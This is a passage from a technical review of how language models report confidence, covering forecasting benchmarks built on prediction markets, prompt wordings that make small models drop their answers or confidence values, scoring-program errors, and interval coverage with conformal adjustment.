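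A tool that scored the agent's answer on demand sharply reduced the errors. This is unsurprising, since the agent could read its score instead of predicting it, but it shows that agents will use a real check when they have one. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, asking the agent to look for bugs may have worked better than a general request to verify because it gave the agent something specific to search for.

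Some overconfidence shows only in an agent's actions. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a set of five machine learning research problems taken from published papers, with the papers' own methods removed. An agent using GPT-5 beat the best method it had been given in only 1 of 15 runs. In a further run, the agent started a training job that stalled almost at once. The log kept showing the same opening line, but the agent kept checking it for at least ten minutes, over more than 55 messages, and carried on as if the job were running.

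The agent never stated a probability, so nobody can score this episode for calibration. In another run, an agent made the opposite mistake and was too pessimistic. It took empty logs as a sign of failure and canceled three jobs after 52 minutes. Both agents acted on a guess about the state of a job without investigating.

### KalshiBench and Prophet Arena

Prediction markets supply questions about the world with clear rules for settling the answers. On the American exchange Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. Two benchmarks from late 2025 use Kalshi's questions and appear to contradict each other.

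*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench and found all five models it tested overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models and settings on Prophet Arena and found ECEs of 0.05 or less for nine of them. The market prices had an ECE of 0.069.

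| | KalshiBench | Prophet Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 300 yes-or-no questions, 28% about sports | 1,367 events with 72,136 possible outcomes; 76% of events about sports |
| Information supplied | The question and its settlement rules | News summaries and current market prices |
| Report requested | Reasoning, "yes" or "no", and confidence that the answer is "yes" | A probability for each listed outcome and a short rationale |
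| Range of ECE | 0.120 to 0.395 | 0.030 to 0.165 |

The choice of models explains little of the disagreement between KalshiBench and Prophet Arena, because two models appear in both. Kimi-K2 had an ECE of 0.298 on KalshiBench and 0.048 on Prophet Arena, and Qwen3-235B had 0.297 and 0.118, although the reasoning settings differed.

### A misread instruction in KalshiBench

Part of the disagreement comes from KalshiBench's ambiguous instructions for reporting confidence. The prompt calls for confidence that the answer is "yes", so a model that gives an event a 5% chance should answer "no" and write 5. But the same prompt describes a model that is 70% confident as one that should be correct about 70% of the time, which suggests confidence in whichever answer the model has chosen. On that reading, the model would answer "no" and write 95.

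GPT-5.2 evidently took the second reading. It answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions but gave only one number below 50. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 often did the same, while Claude mostly followed the instruction. The benchmark treated every number as the probability of "yes". If a model answers "no" with a confidence of 95 and the event does not happen, its Brier penalty should be 0.05² = 0.0025, but the benchmark would give it 0.95² = 0.9025.

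Nel's published figures confirm the problem. The "accuracies" of GPT-5.2's confidence groups imply a total of 121 correct answers, which is the number of questions that resolved to "yes". The model got 196 right. The ECEs of all the models except Claude are therefore unreliable, and so are two of the paper's main conclusions. One is that four of the five models forecast worse than a constant base rate. The other is that extended reasoning harms calibration, a conclusion that rests mainly on GPT-5.2's score.

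Overconfidence, measured on the chosen answer, avoids most of the confusion:

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

The models were still overconfident, but much less than their ECEs suggest. When they stated more than 90% confidence, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. The misread instruction explains only part of the difference between Kimi-K2's ECE here and its 0.048 on Prophet Arena. ECE cannot be smaller than overconfidence, so correct scoring would still give Kimi-K2 an ECE of at least 0.12.

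### Market prices and long lists of outcomes in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena's models could see the market price, which is a fairly well-calibrated forecast. A model that copied it would get the market's ECE of 0.069 without estimating any uncertainty itself. KalshiBench's models had to rely on their training data, which ended months before some of the events.

Yang and colleagues tested how market prices and news affected forecasts of 100 events. Forecasts made with prices alone were nearly as good as those made with both, and forecasts made with neither were the worst. The paper reports only Brier scores for this comparison, so it does not show how much of the good calibration came from the prices.

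Most models didn't simply copy the market price, and they usually gave less extreme probabilities than the market for outcomes that later happened. This caution may have helped them achieve a lower ECE than the market, but it did not clearly make them better forecasters. GPT-5 had the best Brier score, 0.184 ± 0.006, compared with 0.187 ± 0.006 for the market.

The form of the questions may also have lowered ECE. Prophet Arena averages about 53 outcomes per event, and its ECE formula weights all outcomes equally. In a championship with 30 teams, for example, a forecaster who knows nothing about the teams can give each a 1/30 probability of winning and be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one will win. KalshiBench has no such long lists, and 40% of its questions resolved to "yes".

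Small changes in wording probably matter less than what the prompt asks for. Yang and colleagues tried a shorter prompt, a longer one and one rewritten by another model, all asking for the same probabilities. GPT-5's ECE stayed between 0.016 and 0.028. Asking for the probabilities of "yes" and "no" separately, then combining them, improved ECE for four of five models, which suggests a slight bias toward "yes".

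ECE varied more with the selection of events. With the same standard prompt, Grok 4's ECE was 0.043 on the full set and 0.117 on the 100-event subset. Even without the scoring problem, ECEs from KalshiBench's 300 questions and from Prophet Arena would not be directly comparable.

The market prices are the most likely cause of the remaining difference, though only a test of the same models on the same questions, with and without prices, could confirm this. The benchmark results are compatible if models can report sensible probabilities when they are given a good forecast but are overconfident when they have to make their own.

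### Forecasts from the question alone in 2026

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) reports a larger test without market prices. Six models were given only the text of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and had to return a probability for each. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved to "yes" scored 0.216. The Claude models' forecasts therefore contained some information about the individual questions, but not much. Of two older Qwen models, the larger did about as well as the constant forecast and the smaller did worse.

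Li and colleagues also split the Brier score of Claude Opus into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast. The reliability term was 0.012, and its square root is 0.11, so the typical calibration gap was about 11 percentage points. This is close to the ECE of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 on KalshiBench, the one result there that the misread instruction hardly affects. The split does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Perfect calibration would improve the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181, so most of the error comes from not knowing which events will happen.

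Newer versions did not forecast better. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, and Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5, even though Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026 and may include some of the outcomes. Sonnet 4.6 also often failed to return the single probability the task asked for. The researchers could extract one from only 2,294 of its 3,000 replies (76%).

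## When a request for confidence breaks the reply

Sonnet 4.6's missing probabilities are a mild failure. Small models can fail much more severely. Depending on how the request for confidence is worded, a reply may omit the confidence value, the answer, or both. Possible causes include conflicting instructions, training on bare answers, formats that leave no room for reasoning, and software that parses a good reply incorrectly.

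### Seven small models on trivia questions

The preregistered study *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) put 524 trivia questions to seven post-trained models, each small enough to run on a home computer. It used two system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). The first described the task as answering trivia questions and instructed the model to state its confidence, from 0 to 100%, after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the readable reports were 95% or higher. In more than 500 questions, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never reported confidence below 50%.

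Cacioli then applied a validity screen, adapted from the checks that psychologists build into personality questionnaires. It divides the reports at 50% confidence. A model fails at once if it uses fewer than three different values or if more than 95% of its reports fall on one side. Otherwise the main measure is

L = Pr(confidence of at least 50% | the answer is wrong).

A model fails if L is 0.95 or more, meaning that it gives low confidence to at most one in twenty of its wrong answers, unless the estimate is too uncertain. It also fails if it gives low confidence to at least half of its right answers. All seven models failed on their percentage reports.

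The screen is strict enough to fail a model that gave 95% to every right answer and 60% to every wrong one, despite its perfect AUROC of 1. The seven models had AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, and in Cacioli's earlier work the models that passed the screen averaged 0.624. The best of the seven therefore ranked its answers about as well as a typical model that passes. Cacioli replies that such a ranking rests on the few reports below the ceiling, and that a user can't use a number that is the same for nearly every answer. Averaged over the seven models, confidence followed question difficulty (a correlation of 0.50), so the reports contained some information.

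The second system prompt replaced the percentage with ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Cacioli had predicted that at least two models would do better with classes. None did, and most of them stopped answering the questions correctly:

| Model | Replies with a readable confidence | Accuracy of those replies | Right and readable, of 524 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1 |
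| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.2% | 2.0% | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.8% | 2.5% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 96.0% | 4.2% | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 13.5% | 25.4% | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 65.2% | 105 |

With the percentage prompt, the first five models had answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly. The last two instead stopped reporting their confidence in most replies.

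### A prompt that never asks for an answer

The wording of the category prompt probably explains most of this. As printed, it instructs the model to classify its confidence "based on how likely the answer above is to be correct", forbids reasoning and explanation, and lists the ten classes. It never instructs the model to answer the question, and no answer appears above it. A model that followed the prompt literally would reply with only a class, such as "Almost certain". That would explain the first five rows, where nearly every reply has a confidence value but almost none has a right answer. The other two models may have answered the question without choosing a class.

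Cacioli suggests that the ten-class format, the class names or the ban on reasoning may have caused the problem, but does not conclude that categories are a bad idea in general. Other researchers have used the same kind of scale without losing the answers, because they collected the answer first. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model the question and its own earlier answer, then asked for one of ten classes. The chosen classes helped predict which questions the models would later decline to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes the same two-step procedure.

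A longer request can work too. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reprints a prompt that tells the model to review its thinking, pick one of ten confidence classes, and end with its answer and the class in a fixed layout. That prompt is more complex than Cacioli's, but the model receives it after reasoning and answering. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), which introduced the method, labeled classes gave better calibration than bare probabilities.

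The models in Kumaran and colleagues' study were larger than Cacioli's, so the comparison does not settle what caused the collapse. A direct test would add a sentence to the category prompt telling the model to answer the question first, then run the revised prompt on the same seven models. Until someone does this, the collapse is weak evidence that complexity breaks replies, and better evidence that small models can skip the main task when the instructions leave it out, even though the prompt contains the question.

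### Instructions that compete

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) avoided the missing answer by asking for confidence in a follow-up message. They gave five small post-trained models 500 questions from each of five sets, worded in five ways. The follow-up asked for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 and "only the number".

Most of the reports were readable but far too high. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question, the models got between 16% and 29% right, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probability. Asking for a percentage instead changed the gap by less than ten points in four of the five models. On the four easier sets, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability, which fits the hard-easy effect.

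One model, Mistral 7B, often gave no readable number at all. Its parse rate depended on how the original question had been worded, although the request for confidence was always the same:

| Question set | Baseline wording | Instruction before the question | Three worked examples | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 0.2% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 98.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.6% | 36.6% | 86.6% | 99.4% |
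| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 4.6% | 34.6% | 94.8% | 100% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 20.6% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 99.6% | 28.6% | 95.2% |

The failing version, which Karmakar and Chatterjee label a paraphrase, is also their baseline. For the two exam sets at the bottom of the table, this version tells the model to answer "with only the letter of the correct option". No other version in the table contains the word "only". If Mistral treated that instruction as still applying, the later request for a number contradicted it.

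This explanation fits ARC-Challenge well and MMLU-Pro less well. With three worked examples, Mistral's parse rate on MMLU-Pro fell to 28.6% even though the prompt did not demand a bare letter. When Karmakar and Chatterjee changed the follow-up to ask "How confident are you in your answer?" and request a percentage, the parse rate for the baseline wording rose from 20.6% to 77.6% on ARC-Challenge and from 0.2% to 32.4% on SST-2. The eight-token limit on replies may also have contributed to the failures, because a model that began with "My confidence in the answer above is" would run out of room before the number. The other four models mostly handled the same prompts and limit, so this conflict does not affect every small model.

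Small changes to the prompt can also make answers less accurate. Moving the instruction ahead of a short text to be classified lowered accuracy in all five models on both SST-2 and AG News, by 6 to 47 points. The same move made little difference on the two exam sets.

A model that reads images can omit either its answer or its confidence when asked for both. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked two models with about 2 billion parameters to name the dish in a photograph and state their confidence. Each model was tested with three prompt templates on five photographs. Qwen2-VL returned only numbers such as "100" with one template and only the dish with another, although both templates requested an answer line and a confidence line. The third template, which included a completed example, worked on all five photographs.

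The other model, SmolVLM, gave a readable confidence in only one of its 15 attempts, although one of its templates also had an example. Ferdous ran the main experiment on SmolVLM without stated confidence. Five photographs per template are too few to estimate how often a template produces a readable confidence, but they show that the choice of template can determine whether Qwen2-VL reports one.

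The template that made replies readable may also have influenced the confidence scores. Its example read "Confidence: 85", and Qwen2-VL may have stayed close to that number. The model's average confidence was between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions of the main experiment. On very dark photographs, its accuracy fell to 22% but its stated confidence was still 87%. Ferdous accepts that the template may be partly responsible.

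### Training on bare answers

A model that has learned to return only an answer may be unable to add a confidence value on request. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Google's medical model MedGemma 1.5 4B on 23,558 medical images to return a short answer, such as a diagnosis or a cell count. They needed its confidence to compare it with their own system, which outputs a probability for every option. They first asked for probabilities at the end of the user's message, but none of the 726 replies contained a readable confidence. They then used the system prompt to specify a two-line format, with the answer on the first line and the confidence on the second, and none of the 20 replies contained a readable confidence.

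Before fine-tuning, the same model gave a confidence in 8 of 20 replies to the two-line request. A drop from 8 to 0 is too large to attribute to chance, so the fine-tuning probably suppressed the reports. But those reports were of little use, because all eight values were 0.0. The task prompts also contained a competing instruction, such as "Return only the integer count requested", which may be why the original model complied less than half the time. Tang and Chen stopped using stated confidence and instead calculated probabilities from the model's output distribution.

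They conclude that a model has to learn during training to report confidence. Their trials support this for one small model on a narrow task, and they tried only two forms of request on the fine-tuned version.

### The number of instructions

Requests for confidence might also fail because they add to a list of instructions that is already too long. The best-known test of this is IFScale, published by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in 2025, in which a model has to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words. According to *Instruction Capacity*, the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when there were 500. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. When the list was long, most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 words, models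 were noticeably more likely to miss those late in the list.

Later tests found the same decline with other kinds of rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varies the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their layout and their place in the prompt. With 80 rules, almost no reply followed them all, whatever the layout. *Instruction Capacity* uses a very simple kind of rule, replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, so that every rule is equally hard. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about half as many when every word had to change.

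A confidence request adds a handful of instructions, far fewer than in these tests, and most of them are easy to follow on their own. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always added a title or avoided commas when that was the only rule, but it managed an exact character count 62% of the time. Writing a number after an answer is more like adding a title than hitting a character count. So the number of instructions alone is a poor explanation for the collapse in Cacioli's study, where both prompts were short.

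Conflict and position matter more for short prompts. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tested up to ten instructions at a time and found that tension between instructions is an important reason models follow them less well as more are added. A longer list has more pairs that can conflict, but a list of two can also contain a conflict, such as "only the letter" and "state your confidence."

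The position of a required item matters here because a confidence value usually comes at the end of the answer. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) combines format rules with a separate task, such as solving arithmetic problems. According to the summary in *Instruction Capacity*, compliance with the format rules fell by 2% to 21%, but by up to 50% for rules that apply at the end of the answer. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%, which makes it a simple remedy for missing confidence values. The format rules could also reduce accuracy on the task, and one model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 27%.

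### Formats that leave no room to reason

Researchers disagree about why a strict format can make answers worse. The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which found that format restrictions can hinder reasoning, although they help with classification. The paper attributes much of the harm to constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required format.

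*The Format Tax* comes to a different conclusion. It tested 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, and the format made a statistically significant difference in 39. In 36 of those, the effect appeared even when the prompt only requested the format. Adding constrained decoding raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free-text replies were 61.5% accurate.

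*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three other models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, about 4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Since most of the drop from enforcement comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the two results can both be right. Some models lose accuracy when they try to produce the format, and a few lose much more when software enforces it.

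The room a format leaves for reasoning seems to matter more than its syntax. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini solved 60% of hard mathematics problems in free text and 51% when it only had to return valid JSON, a difference that could be chance. With a long, detailed JSON template, accuracy was 34%. When the model had to submit its answer through a function call, a structured message meant for another program, it wrote no reasoning beforehand and got 10% right. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid template takes up more of a small model's capacity than of a large one's, and warns that the answer can be wrong even when its format is perfect.

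The parse rate counts such a reply as a success. If stated confidence stays the same while the format lowers accuracy, every point of lost accuracy adds a point of overconfidence. A developer who requires confidence in JSON should therefore compare accuracy with and without the requirement. However, lack of room to reason cannot explain much of Cacioli's result, because trivia questions need little reasoning and banning it would hardly take a model from 59% or more to almost zero.

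### Good replies that software misreads

Sometimes the reply is fine and the error is in the scoring program, as Karmakar and Chatterjee found in their own work. On ARC-Challenge, the five models averaged 79.6% with the ordinary prompts. When prompted to think step by step and give the letter on the last line, they averaged 14.2%, and all five scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

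The scoring program had counted an answer as right only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter. After reasoning step by step, the models tended to put the letter inside a sentence, such as "The correct answer is B". When a program searched the same replies for such phrases, average accuracy was 75.5%. As a second fix, the researchers added "Final answer:" to each reply and made the model choose one letter, which raised the average to 80.8%. The change of format had therefore done little or no harm to the answers themselves.

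Accuracy far below chance is a useful warning of this kind of error, since a model that had only become worse would still guess right some of the time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* traces an impossibly low early score for Qwen to a similar fault, a length limit that cut off the model's thinking. Open trivia questions have no chance level to compare against, so Cacioli's near-zero scores alone do not show whether the answers were missing or misread. Cacioli has released the data, and reading a few dozen replies would settle the question.

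Token probability can also be scored in more than one way. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated it both as the raw probability of the chosen letter and as that letter's share of the probability given to all valid letters. The two methods produced ECEs that differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral had an ECE of 0.891 by the first method and 0.066 by the second. The result of comparing stated confidence with token probability can therefore depend entirely on which method a researcher picks.

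### What dropping failed replies does to the scores

Most studies leave out replies with no readable confidence, which biases the results if those replies differ from the rest. Let r be the parse rate, a₁ the accuracy on readable replies and a₂ the accuracy on the dropped ones. Accuracy over all replies is r·a₁ + (1 − r)·a₂, so looking only at the readable ones overstates it by

(1 − r) × (a₁ − a₂).

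In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages, asking once for an answer with stated confidence and once for the letter alone. In English, 7.3% of the replies with stated confidence were unreadable. With the letter-only prompt, the models got 48% of the questions behind those unreadable replies right, compared with 71% of the rest, so the dropped questions were harder. The formula gives a bias of 0.073 × 23 = 1.7 points. With Mistral's parse rate of 42.4% on MMLU-Pro, the same difference in accuracy would produce a bias of 13 points.

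Even a small bias from excluding unreadable replies can reverse a comparison. In the African languages, on questions where both replies were readable, the prompt for stated confidence had an accuracy of 36.5%, against 35.7% for the letter-only prompt. When unreadable replies counted as wrong, its accuracy fell to 33.4%, against 35.4% for the letter-only prompt. Grimbly also filled in the missing confidence values with either the model's average or 100%, which raised average ECE by 0.03 to 0.04 in the African languages and by 0.05 to 0.06 in English.

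Leaving out replies without a readable confidence can also make a model look less accurate than it is. With Cacioli's percentage prompt, 18.8% of right answers lacked a readable confidence, compared with 10.1% of wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy was 65%, its accuracy among the remaining replies would be 62.7%, and it would look slightly more overconfident than it was. Researchers therefore cannot correct for missing reports by assuming that the questions were hard.

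Averaging parse rates can hide how much they vary between prompts. Mistral nearly always gave a confidence number with some prompts and almost never with others, but its average over the 20 combinations in the table above is 66%. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend publishing the parse rate for every combination of model, question set and prompt. They left combinations with parse rates below 80% out of their calibration averages.

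### Frontier models

The direct evidence that asking for confidence can make a model omit its answer or its confidence report comes mainly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. None of these experiments gave the same defective prompts to a leading model. Among the ten small models Karmakar and Chatterjee tested, larger ones were not consistently less sensitive to changes in the prompt.

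Leading models sometimes lose or misreport the confidence number, as Sonnet 4.6 did on the Polymarket questions and GPT-5.2 did on KalshiBench. None has shown anything comparable to the near-total loss of answers in Cacioli's study.

When leading models give a readable confidence report, its quality varies widely. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was 76.0% accurate with an ECE of 0.069, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 82.7% accurate with an ECE of 0.086. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344, and a human tester did better than every model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol reported 90% to 100% confidence in almost all its answers. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5's reported confidence varied more.

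## Asking for ranges, word scales and full distributions

When the answer is a number, a model can express its uncertainty as a range. If it gives 95% intervals for many quantities, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. Coverage is the share of intervals that do. Coverage below the requested level means the intervals are too narrow, so the model is overconfident.

### FermiEval: estimates to the nearest power of ten

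*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One question asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is 13, meaning 10¹³. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model for two whole numbers, L and U, so that the answer would lie between 10^L and 10^U with a given confidence.

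Intervals that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time on average. When asked for 90% intervals, GPT-4o mini gave ranges that contained the answer 63% of the time. The figure was 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals, so asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference.

A model could reach any coverage with uselessly wide ranges. The interval score therefore penalizes width as well as misses, and lower is better:

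score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the interval misses the truth)

Here α is the share of intervals expected to miss the true value at the stated confidence level. For a 95% interval α is 0.05, so each power of ten by which the interval misses adds 2/0.05 = 40 points to the score. If the true exponent is 7, the interval from 5 to 6 is one unit wide and misses by one, so it scores 1 + 40 = 41. The interval from 4 to 8 contains 7, so it scores only its width, 4.

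The score rewards honest reporting. Raising the lower end of the interval by a small step always reduces the width penalty by that step, but it adds 2/α times the step whenever the truth lies below the interval. These two effects cancel on average when the truth has a probability of α/2 of lying below. The same holds at the upper end, so the best 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance that the truth lies below it and a 2.5% chance that it lies above.

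Epstein and colleagues attribute the flat coverage to truncated beliefs. They assume the model has a full probability distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it in each reply. The slice starts at a random point and holds a share β of the probability. At confidence level 1 − α, a correct interval for the slice covers β(1 − α) of the full distribution, so coverage can never exceed β. GPT-4o mini's 64% coverage at the 99% level implies a β of about 0.65. That predicts 58% coverage at the 90% level and 61% at the 95% level, close to the observed 63% and 59%.

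A simpler explanation fits about as well: the model may give much the same interval whatever confidence level the prompt specifies. But the theory also makes a testable prediction that different replies should use different slices, so combining the bounds from many replies to the same question should recover the full range. Epstein and colleagues prove this mathematically but report no experiment testing it.

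### Widening the intervals with known answers

Conformal adjustment corrects the intervals without explaining why they are too narrow. It has four steps:

1. Collect the model's intervals for n calibration questions whose answers are known.
2. For each question, compute s = max(L − y, y − U), where y is the true exponent. This is the distance by which the interval missed, and it is negative if the truth lay inside.
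3. Sort the n values from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call this value q.
4. Widen every new interval by q at both ends, to L − q and U + q.

With 500 calibration questions and a 95% level, k is 0.95 × 501 = 475.95, rounded up to 476. If the 476th value is 3, an interval from 5 to 6 becomes 2 to 9. The method works because a new question of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that its s is no larger than q is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

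The adjustment brought the coverage of all three models close to the requested level and improved every interval score. GPT-4o mini's scores were:

| Level requested | Intervals as stated | After conformal adjustment | Intervals from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 109.0 | 191.0 |

At the 99% level, the score fell by 54% for GPT-4o mini and by 59% on average across the three models. The guarantee holds only on average, and only for questions like those used for calibration. Because the adjustment widens every interval by the same amount, it adds no information about which estimates are weak.

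The last column comes from a method that needs no calibration questions. The researchers read the probabilities that GPT-4o mini gave to different exponents, added them up from the most likely exponent down until they reached the requested level, and took the range those exponents spanned. Coverage rose to between 85% and 90%, so the output distribution reflected more uncertainty than the intervals the model wrote. The score at the 90% level still got worse, presumably because some ranges were very wide.

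### Intervals from newer models

Newer models do widen their intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, but not by enough. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 forecasting questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025, and a news archive to search. The share of answers that fell within a model's 90% intervals ranged from 61.5% to 79.1%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. GPT-5.4's intervals covered 75% of answers when the prompt named the 90% level and 68% when it named none. Three models tested at levels from 80% to 95% gave wider intervals as the level rose, but their coverage fell further below the requested level. Most models did worse on large quantities, covering over 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

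Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much lower coverage. They asked 11 models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and the models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 just under 10%.

The prompt's wording may partly explain why the ranges are too narrow. In an example prompt, the model is told to give a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval", which in survey research usually covers only sampling error. For a result of 50% from 500 respondents, that is about four points on either side. A model that is unsure of the percentage should give a much wider range, but it may have learned to write the narrow intervals used for sampling error.

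Hobor and colleagues also used conformal adjustment, but divided each miss by the width of the model's interval so that wide intervals grow more than narrow ones. Coverage came close to 95% in most cases. However, they had at most 30 calibration answers for each combination of model, effort setting and question set. With 30 answers, k is 0.95 × 31 rounded up, or 30, so the largest miss relative to interval width determines how much all the intervals widen.

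Longer reasoning did not reliably raise coverage. Across the models Hobor and colleagues tested, it widened the intervals without significantly raising coverage. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not clearly raise GPT-5.1's. If the token limit is too low, a reasoning model may also give no interval at all. At Hobor and colleagues' lowest setting, 89% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's replies were unusable because the model used up its 2,000 tokens before answering.

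Models can be overconfident even when they have data to analyze. In *CausalDS* (2026), agents estimate the average effect of a treatment from data, and every model's 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Models can also be overconfident when asked for full probability distributions. According to Hobor and colleagues, the distributions that six leading models gave on the OpenEstimate benchmark were often inaccurate and overconfident, and asking in different ways improved them only modestly.

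### Reasoning before a confidence report

Longer reasoning has had clearer benefits for stated confidence in short factual answers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* compares reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base, which isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing unrelated commercial products would. Most of the models have 32 billion parameters. They answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, assessed their confidence in each answer and chose one of ten named classes, each with a range such as 0.9–1.0.

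In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure in the main results. On the trivia set TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.129, while its reasoning counterpart, R1-Distill, had an ECE of 0.042 and nearly the same accuracy. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence classes. The three exceptions are all in AUROC, and the appendix adds a fourth, a slightly higher ECE for R1-Distill on one mathematics set. The main tables give identical figures for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. This is probably a copying error, in which case the count reflects only five models.

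The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill's written reasoning and asked for the answer and confidence again. GPT-4.1 did the rewriting for the two middle rows of this table, which gives the results on TriviaQA:

| Removed from the reasoning | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| The assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
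| Alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| All reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives mattered most, and explicitly assessing confidence mattered little. Without hedges, the model became more overconfident, but its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better, because it gave almost every answer either 95% or 65%. The answers it gave 95% were mostly right, and the ones it gave 65% were mostly wrong.

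These results show that the confidence report depends heavily on the text before it. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning process itself improves calibration, since removing the alternatives also leaves a one-sided case for the answer. A second experiment supports that claim: adding three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning to the prompt improved calibration in all three ordinary models tested. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, although it had been 0.084 when the model gave its answer and confidence in a single reply. Making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" did not consistently improve calibration further.

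### Words, labeled ranges and free numbers

The same study also tested the classes without their numerical ranges, and let models choose any probability without classes. The next table shows averages for seven models, leaving out Qwen3's thinking mode because of the probable copying error. NonambigQA is a harder set of factual questions.

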